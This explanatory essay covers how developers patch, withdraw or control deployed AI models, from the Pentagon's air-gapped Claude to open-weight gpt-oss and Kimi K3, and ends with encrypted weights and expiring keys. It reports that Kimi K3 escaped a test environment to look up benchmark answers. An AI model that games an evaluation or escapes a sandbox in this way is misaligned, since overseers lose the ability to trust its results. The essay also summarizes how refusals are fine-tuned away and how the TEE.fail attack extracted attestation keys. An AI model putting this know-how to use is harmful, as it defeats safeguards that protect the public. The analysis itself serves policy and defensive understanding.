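On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

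If Anthropic can't interfere with a deployed model, it also can't repair one. It can only offer a new version, and the Pentagon now says it fears new versions. A customer that distrusts its supplier may prefer to keep the old version, even with a known flaw.

### How a fix gets in

Suppose Anthropic finds that a certain wording makes Claude misreport what a document says, and that Claude Gov probably has the same flaw. The California court's account of the Pentagon's procedure implies roughly these steps:

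1. Anthropic reports the flaw to the Pentagon. If the flaw appears only in military work, the Pentagon has to report it to Anthropic, which can't see the prompts.
2. Anthropic trains a new model. Claude doesn't take patches as ordinary software does, so the new model completely replaces the old one.
3. Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or to its main contractor.
4. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test it. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback.
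5. The Pentagon approves the model, and someone with access to the network installs it.

Most of the quicker fixes would not change how Claude Gov responds. The commercial version of Claude has classifiers that can block an exchange, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Making the monitor more sensitive would change the Pentagon's records but not the model's answers. Anthropic's usage policy is only a contract, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

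A system-prompt edit is probably the fastest fix. Anthropic could send the Pentagon a sentence, and whoever maintains the application could add it without waiting for new weights. The Pentagon would still want to test the change, and Anthropic would have to rely on the Pentagon to report whether it worked.

The Pentagon can also switch off its own copy, but customers vary a lot in how quickly they can do without a model. On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management announced the same day that it had blocked access, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its units up to 180 days, presumably because they had built more on Claude. If someone found a serious flaw in the military copy, commanders would have the same difficulty doing without it and might well keep using it until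 a replacement arrived.

### Gemini and GPT behind an air gap

Google sells a comparable arrangement for Gemini. Since August 2025, customers have been able to run the model on Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software that they install in their own data centres. The air-gapped version has no link to Google Cloud or the internet, so updates have to come in as files. The operator who loads them may be Google, a partner company or the customer. Google also offers a connected version, which it can manage remotely.

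Two customers can run Gemini on similar machines in their own buildings and receive a fix at very different times. Google may be able to send a new filter to a connected customer over the network. An air-gapped customer has to wait for someone to carry the filter in, and may want to test it first.

OpenAI's models reach isolated networks through Microsoft. In May 2024, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put GPT-4 on a cloud for US intelligence agencies with no connection to the internet. It described the model as static, meaning GPT-4 could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them. This protects secrets, but the model also keeps its original flaws until someone replaces it. A correction from OpenAI has to go through Microsoft and then the agency. Google makes both the model and the platform, so its corrections go through one fewer company.

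An air gap makes some flaws less dangerous. An outsider can't send a new jailbreak to a machine with no outside connection, and the users have security clearances. But a tendency to misread documents or agree with the user does as much harm on an isolated network as anywhere else, and the developer is less likely to hear about it.

### When anyone can download the model

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In the model card, the safety document released with them, OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI also says businesses may need to build their own versions of the protections in its API.

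If the law firm runs gpt-oss-120b on a server in its office, OpenAI has no traffic to limit and no account to suspend. OpenAI has published a classifier model, gpt-oss-safeguard, that the firm could run alongside it, but the firm doesn't have to. If OpenAI released a corrected gpt-oss, the old file on the firm's server would work as before. Deleting the original from download sites would not affect that file or the copies other people had posted elsewhere.

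A developer has more influence over the companies that host published weights for others. AWS, for example, has offered OpenAI's gpt-oss on Bedrock since the week of its release. OpenAI could ask AWS and a few other large hosts to switch to a corrected version or add a filter. If they agreed, many ordinary users would get the fix, but attackers could avoid those hosts.

A licence gives the developer little help in an emergency. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permanently and irrevocably allows users to copy and modify the model if they meet a few conditions. Other developers set stricter terms, but to enforce any licence, the developer has to find out who broke it, sue them, and win in a court whose orders they can't ignore. That may work against a company with a public product, but it won't stop an anonymous criminal group within days.

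The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Few people own enough computing power to run a model that large, but any hosting company can run it. Forkast puts the download at 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and notes that people can run the model on networks with no outside connection.

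British and American government evaluators had tested K3 before Moonshot released the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. It beat GLM-5.2, which the US standards agency NIST calls the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026, but was well behind the best closed models. On 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never got its own code to run, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

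The UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless warned that such models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In August, after Moonshot had released the weights, K3 drew more scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could try to train this behavior out of its next model, but it could not change the copies of K3 that people already had.

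Anzen Research, which audits AI models, tested K3 on Moonshot's own service with a filter active, and on another company's servers with the official weights and no such filter. The results differed materially. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the filter, because K3 was also allowed to reason before answering in the first setting but not in the second. Still, the audit shows that a safety test of a developer's service is a poor guide to how the same weights behave elsewhere.

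### Refusals and missing knowledge

Some protections are included in the weights that people download. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or leave dangerous material out of its training data so that it has less to reveal. Both measures have to be in place before the weights are released.

The experiments on fine-tunes showed that refusals are easy to remove, and someone who holds the weights doesn't have to get training examples past a host's data filter. In 2024, one researcher removed the refusals from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in a minute on a single processor.

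OpenAI assumed that attackers would fine-tune gpt-oss for harmful uses, so it tried this itself before releasing the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b until it almost never refused, then trained it further on biology tasks, with a web browser, and on hacking exercises. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "high" danger level in both fields. In biology, they did slightly better than existing open models.

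OpenAI therefore justified publishing gpt-oss by arguing that even a version with no safeguards wouldn't be very dangerous. This argument is sound but limited, because each stronger open model needs a new test, and a developer that misjudges the danger can't take the model back.

Removing knowledge lasts longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch with and without documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers filtered out the documents with a keyword list, then a classifier for doubtful cases, which added less than 1% to the computing needed. The models trained without the documents did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

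The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models still resisted this fine-tuning after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, holding out more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Refusal training leaves a dangerous ability in place, but if the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find that material and train the model on it.

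But 300 million tokens is a small fraction of the models' original training data, so a well-funded attacker could train them on more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right papers, or gives the model a search tool, can bypass much of the protection. The models also have only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from harmless ones.

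### Moonshot's cut to hacking skill

In October 2026, Moonshot tried removing material from the training of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot took out cyberattack material so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models could do.

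Moonshot compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Out of 200 hacking tasks, the released model would solve 162 and the unfiltered one 181. The released model failed twice as often but kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered model's ability. It was also far better at hacking than K3, so anyone who switched from K3 for the other improvements also got a much stronger hacking tool.

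By its own figures, Moonshot achieved its aim, which was more modest than making the model safe. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model, which is also open, so an attacker gained little on this test from the new release. But if every developer used the same standard, the limit would rise whenever one of them published a stronger model.

Filtering is likely to be less effective in cybersecurity than in biology. A programmer who understands memory errors well enough to fix them also knows a lot about exploiting them, and Moonshot wanted a model that was excellent at programming. K3.1 Pro is also K3 with much more training, and the filter presumably affected only the added training, so whatever K3 had learned about attacks was still in the weights. That probably makes the missing skill easier to restore than the missing biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models were never trained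 on the material.

Moonshot left itself a little time for corrections. It put K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Until it published them, it could still tighten a filter, retrain the model or cancel the release. A longer gap would let outside testers find more of the flaws while the developer could still fix them. But the developer would lose some of the attention that a new open model gets, and customers who need their own copy would have to wait longer.

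### Encrypted weights and expiring keys

Some researchers want to let customers run the model on their own machines while the developer keeps some control. One design encrypts the stored weights and lets only approved hardware and software decrypt them.

It depends on attestation, a way for a machine to prove what software it is running. The processor contains a secret signing key from its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If both checks pass, the server sends the key to the weights, which the processor decrypts inside a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read.

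Much of this technology exists. Nvidia's recent AI processors support it, and Google uses it for Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described a similar design for protecting customers' prompts and stopping thieves from taking the weights.

If each key had an expiry date, this protection could also be used to deliver fixes. Suppose keys last 30 days and Anthropic issues a better classifier. Anthropic takes the old software off the approved list, and no copy can then renew its key until its operator installs the new version. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a think tank, discussed a related scheme called offline licensing, in which the chip itself stops working unless its owner keeps loading new signed licences. Either scheme could work on an isolated network, because the new key or licence is a small file that someone can carry in.

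If renewal dates are spread evenly, copies that don't update stop after half the key's life on average, and the last one stops after the whole of it:

| Key lasts | Average wait until an old copy stops | Longest wait | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 365 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 52 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 12 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 4 |

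A one-day key would work nearly as fast as a suspension, but an isolated network would need a new key delivered every day, and one missed delivery would stop the model. With a 90-day key, a jailbreak could stay useful for three months.

The main objection is that a switch for stopping dangerous copies can also stop those used by a hospital or an army. Someone who stole the developer's signing key or broke into the key server could shut down every copy at once. A government could also order the developer to shut them down, much as a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. In August 2025, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, called kill switches in chips a gift to hackers and hostile actors. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese officials had just questioned it about possible back doors in its chips, but the security argument doesn't depend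 on Nvidia's motives.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude shows how such a customer would react to a shutdown switch. The Pentagon cited the fear of a shutdown in the middle of an operation even though Claude had no such switch, so it would be very unlikely to buy a model that had one.

Reber made an exception for features the owner controls, such as wiping a lost phone, and the same idea could work here. The Pentagon could run the key server on its own network and decide when an old version expires. Anthropic would send a signed notice that a version was unsafe, and the server would warn users or block the version according to the Pentagon's rules. Anthropic would have no power over the copy, but the notices would help with the more common problem of an old version that stays in service because nobody has replaced it.

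These locks are also weaker when the person they are meant to restrain owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker could pass off an unapproved machine as an approved one to the key server and receive the weights. The attack needs physical access and some skill, so most businesses would never try it. A state that wanted the model would try it, and would need to succeed only once, because anyone can copy the weights after they are decrypted.

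Expiring keys therefore suit customers the developer knows and broadly trusts. They can't help with gpt-oss or Kimi K3, whose weights people have already downloaded unencrypted. Using them for future models would mean no longer publishing weights openly, so researchers and small companies would need the developer's permission to study or change a model.
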